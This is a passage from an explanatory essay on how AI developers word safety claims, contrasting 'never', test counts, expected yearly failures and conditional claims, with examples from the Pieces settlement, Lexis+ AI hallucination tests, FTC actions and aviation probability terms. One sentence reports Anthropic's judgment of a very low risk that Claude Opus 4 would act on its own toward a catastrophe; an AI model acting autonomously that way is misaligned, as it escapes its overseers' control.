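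In September 2024, the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with Pieces (*Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation*, 2024). Paxton's office considered the company's advertised hallucination rates "likely inaccurate". Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it had stated its rate accurately. The agreement carried no fine, and because the two sides settled, no court decided what the true rate was.

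The settlement terms were mostly about wording. Pieces had to explain what its metrics meant and how it calculated them. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* reports that it could instead have an outside auditor substantiate them. Pieces also had to tell customers about known or reasonably knowable harms. *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation* (Rangel, 2024) reports that it had to stop making unsubstantiated claims about accuracy. Rangel expected these duties to last through 2029.

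### "We expect about 365 a year"

People find it easier to understand a number of cases than a rate. If the developer of the sampling assistant knows its failure rate, she can say:

"At a billion queries a day, we expect about 365 answers with such instructions over the next year, and it is practically certain that there will be at least one."

To predict how many failures will occur each day, a developer needs an estimate of the failure rate and a forecast of traffic, and she should publish the prediction's likely error. Ten million tests without a failure are not enough, because they are compatible with anything from zero to about 300 failures a day.

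Before testing, the filtered assistant also had an average of 365 failures a year, but "we expect about 365" would have described a year that was almost impossible. Its developer should have said:

"We will most likely have no such answers. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the filter is faulty, and if it is, we would expect about a thousand such answers a day until we fixed it."

OpenAI has published figures that readers can convert into numbers of people. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), it estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If those shares still held at 1.2 billion weekly users, they would come to 1.8 million and 840,000 people a week. OpenAI warned that because such conversations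 are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the results a lot.

A reader could mistake these figures, which describe what users bring to the chatbot, for the number of people it harms. To estimate the number of harmful answers, OpenAI would also have to report how often ChatGPT responds badly in such conversations. If it did so in 1% of these conversations, and each person had one a week, the first figure would imply 18,000 bad responses a week.

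### "We designed it to prevent this"

A developer can say truthfully that she designed a system to prevent a harm if she can show what she did and that the safeguard was switched on. A listener will probably also assume that the design works. The developer of the sampling assistant should therefore add what she knows about failures:

"We trained the assistant to refuse requests for these instructions. It still gives them on rare occasions."

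The second sentence makes the company look worse, but without it the company could easily use the first to suggest "never" and still have an excuse if the harm occurred.

### "It cannot do this while the filter is running"

The strongest alternative names a condition and says that the harm is impossible while it holds. The filtered assistant's developer might say:

"While the filter that we inspected is running without changes, the assistant cannot send these instructions. We check every hour that it is."

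The developer needs evidence of how the filter works and a way to find out when the condition stops holding. If she can't check the condition, or often breaks it by updating the filter, the claim gives users very little protection. Users also can't tell whether the filter is running.

LexisNexis, which sells legal research software, advertised that its Lexis+ AI tool gave "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", a claim that many lawyers could have misread. It is plausible if it means that every link leads to a real document, because software can check whether a cited case is in a database before linking to it. But a real case may not support what the tool says about it.

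In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested this tool and similar ones on just over 200 legal questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. By that measure, Lexis+ AI hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, and a rival tool from Thomson Reuters on about 33%. LexisNexis replied that its promise covered only the linked citations. That is a fair reading of the full sentence, but a busy lawyer would probably remember "100% hallucination-free". The percentages are for the 2024 versions of these tools and are weak evidence of how the current ones perform.

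### Aviation's "extremely improbable"

Aircraft regulators have spent decades attaching fixed meanings to words for rare events. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains its terms in an advisory circular, which recommends ways to comply with the rules but isn't binding itself. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) defines each term both in words and as an average probability per flight hour:

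| Term | Expected occurrence | Order of magnitude per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | At least once in the life of each aeroplane of a type | 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵ |
| Remote | Not to each aeroplane, but perhaps several times across a number of them | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷ |
| Extremely remote | Not to each aeroplane, but perhaps a few times across the whole fleet | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ |
| Extremely improbable | Not at all in the life of the whole fleet | 10⁻⁹ or less |

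Any failure that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aeroplane, must be extremely improbable. The wording in the last row is close to a claim that such a failure will never happen. It covers every aeroplane of the type for as long as any of them flies, so it specifies the number of uses, which a rate alone does not.

The two definitions agree only for fleets of a certain size. Suppose that 1,000 aeroplanes each fly 50,000 hours, or 50 million hours in all. A failure with a probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour has a 5% chance of happening at least once. In a fleet of 10,000 such aeroplanes, the chance is 39%, and it is hard to describe a failure that likely as "not anticipated".

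The sampling assistant answers 50 million queries in 72 minutes. If each query counts as a flight hour, the assistant meets aviation's numerical threshold for "extremely improbable" but not its wording, which covers the whole fleet. An AI developer borrowing from aviation should use that wording rather than the number.

The 10⁻⁹ figure was also derived in a way that doesn't apply to AI. When British regulators were certifying Concorde in the 1960s, they put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of them to aircraft systems. They wanted to keep accidents caused by systems below 10⁻⁷ per hour. They assumed that an aeroplane had no more than a hundred possible catastrophic system failures and gave each an equal share of that limit, which is 10⁻⁹ per hour. Nobody has a comparable accident rate for chatbots or a list of a hundred ways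 they can fail. Navaie adds that AI systems don't have the stable behaviour this calculation needs.

The FAA doesn't let a manufacturer rely on the number alone either. A calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The FAA also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however improbable the manufacturer thinks that failure is. For systems too complex to test exhaustively, it accepts "development assurance", which means controlling and checking the whole design process to reduce errors. It considers numerical estimates of crew errors unfeasible, which is relevant to chatbots because their failures depend heavily on what users do.

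One of the FAA's examples matches the filtered assistant. A catastrophe requires two failures, one of which can stay hidden, like a fault in the filter. If the hidden failure is present with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and the other then has a probability of 1 in a million per flight hour, the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. But a manufacturer may use this calculation only after showing that it couldn't practically remove the problem, for instance by adding a monitor that detects the hidden fault. Under the same rule, the filtered assistant's developer would have to explain why she hadn't added such a monitor.

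### What does "very low risk" mean?

AI developers also describe risk in words, but they have no shared table defining those words. OpenAI (2024) rated GPT-4o "low" for cybersecurity and "medium" for persuasion in its system card, a document about the model's abilities and safety tests. These ratings were grades on OpenAI's own scale of dangerous capabilities, not estimates of how many harmful answers to expect. In 2025 OpenAI dropped the two lowest levels and kept "High" and "Critical".

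In a 2025 pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic judged that there was a very low but not completely negligible risk that the model would act on its own in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. To its credit, Anthropic didn't call the risk zero. But "very low" may mean one in a hundred to one reader and one in a million to another. If the company can't defend a specific number, it could at least give a range or name a more familiar risk it considers comparable.

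"Low risk" can mean that the harm is unlikely, that it would be mild, or that the model lacks the skill to cause it. The FAA avoids this confusion by grading severity separately from probability. A developer could do the same and define its probability terms over the whole deployment. For example, "remote" could always mean that the developer expects a few cases among all users before the next model replaces this one.

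### Evidence has to come first

Under the US Federal Trade Commission's 1984 policy statement on advertising substantiation, a company must have a reasonable basis for an objective advertising claim *before* publishing it. A developer that claimed without evidence that its system would never cause a harm could break this rule even if the harm never occurred. Vague praise such as "the most helpful assistant ever" usually isn't objective enough for the rule to apply.

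How much evidence is reasonable depends partly on how much a false claim would harm people, how much a true one would benefit them, and how hard the evidence is to get. The first two factors are L and G in the threshold for justified assertion, so the FTC in effect asks for better evidence when a mistake would do more damage. If an advertisement mentions a particular level of proof, the company must have at least that level.

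The FTC also considers how reasonable consumers would interpret an advertisement. If they took "no harmful answers in ten million tests" to mean that the system never gives harmful answers, the company might have to substantiate that broader claim.

The FTC has applied these principles to AI. In December 2024 it accused IntelliVision, which makes facial recognition software, of having no evidence for its claim that the software had zero gender or racial bias. "Zero bias" is much like "never", since a single clear counterexample can refute it. In 2025 the FTC took action against Workado, which claimed that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98% accurate. Independent testing had found it 53% accurate on general-purpose text. Both companies settled.

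### A code for safety claims

Companies can meet advertising rules without giving researchers enough information to check a claim. Navaie proposes a stricter code of eight principles for AI safety research. The principle most relevant to wording is that a claim's strength should match the evidence for it. Researchers would also keep a register of their assumptions, the failures they can think of and the evidence that would prove them wrong. They would state what a result doesn't imply, under what conditions people may rely on it, and what would trigger an update. A developer who claims that a system will never cause a given harm would therefore publish about a page of conditions with the claim.

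The code's requirements increase with the stakes. An early idea needs little more than a clear label as conjecture, a short list of uncertainties and a disclosure of conflicts of interest. A claim used to justify deploying a system must meet all eight principles, including a check by independent people who try to break it. If publishing some detail would help attackers, a committee with outside members may withhold it, but must publicly record that it did so and when it will reconsider.

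Navaie's team scored eight influential papers from 0 to 2 on each principle. Every paper got 1 for matching claims to evidence and 0 for keeping a structured account of uncertainty. In a separate pilot with ten papers, nine discussed their limitations but none cited an independent check of its main claim.

This evidence is thin, as Navaie accepts. The team chose the eight papers by hand, and a second, outside coder scored only three of them. Navaie also writes that independent verification scored near zero in every group of papers, but the published scores average about 0.6 out of 2, and only the red-teaming papers got zero. Nobody has yet shown that following the code leads to fewer false claims.

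Navaie aims to make claims easier to check and doesn't offer to certify that any system is safe. The code is written for research claims, so a marketing department could ignore it. A company that adopted it alone would face hostile checks that its competitors avoided, so Navaie expects that journals, funders and regulators will have to require it. A company could also produce an impressive register with nothing useful in it. Navaie suggests random audits and a public place to report errors, which would make this harder but wouldn't prevent it.

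### When should a developer take a claim back?

A developer who learns of a harmful answer may have to withdraw what she said, depending on how she worded it:

| Claim | After one harmful answer in deployment |
|---|---|
| "It will never happen" | False, so she must withdraw it |
| "None in ten million tests" | Still true, but misleading unless she mentions the failure |
| "Fewer than 3 in 10 million" | Still plausible |
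| "About 365 a year" | Exactly what she predicted |
| "We designed it to prevent this" | Still true, but misleading if she says nothing about the failure |
| "It cannot happen while the filter is running" | False if the filter was running unchanged; otherwise the condition failed |

For claims about rates, the developer has to decide how many failures would make her retract the claim. The sampling assistant averages one failure a day, and chance alone should produce a day with five or more about once a year. She would have reason to retract "about 365 a year" after a week of such days, but not after only one. She should choose the limit in advance, because she will be tempted to explain away each bad week as it comes.

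The conditional claim needs similar care, because the developer could add a new condition after every failure and never admit a mistake. If the harmful answer got through while the filter was running, she could say she had really meant "while the filter is running and nobody writes in Welsh". To prevent that, she has to publish the condition before anything goes wrong and treat any change to it as a retraction of the old claim.

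She should also withdraw a claim when she loses her evidence for it, even if no harm has occurred. If she finds out that the engineer never opened the filter, she no longer has grounds for saying that it is sound. She also loses her evidence if she replaces the model she tested. As with the red light in the shop, withdrawing a claim doesn't always mean that she was wrong to make it, but she shouldn't leave it on the website once she knows the evidence is gone.

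A developer who retracts a claim should also directly tell the customers who relied on it, and tell them what to do in the meantime. If a school switched off its own filter because the developer said a harm would never happen, a corrected footnote in a system card won't help the school.

### Should anyone be allowed to say plain "never"?

A developer can sometimes reasonably say "never", though banning the word would avoid all these difficulties. People use it every day without trouble. A parent may say that the babysitter would never hit a child, and nobody expects a failure rate. If a customer asks whether a calculator app with no access to her bank account might empty it, "No, it will never do that" is a better answer than a tiny probability, which would suggest that the danger was worth thinking about.

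Even the FAA allows such judgements. Manufacturers must normally assume that any single part can fail, but they may disregard a failure if any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude that it "simply would not occur". The FAA forbids them to base this judgement on probabilities, so they have to point to something about the part itself.

Ordinary conversation also has safeguards that a public announcement lacks. When an engineer tells a colleague "it'll never do that", the colleague can ask why and knows roughly how much the engineer tends to exaggerate. If the engineer is wrong, she can correct herself the next morning. A company that puts the same words on its website may be speaking to a billion people who can't question it and don't know whether an engineer or the marketing department chose the word "never".
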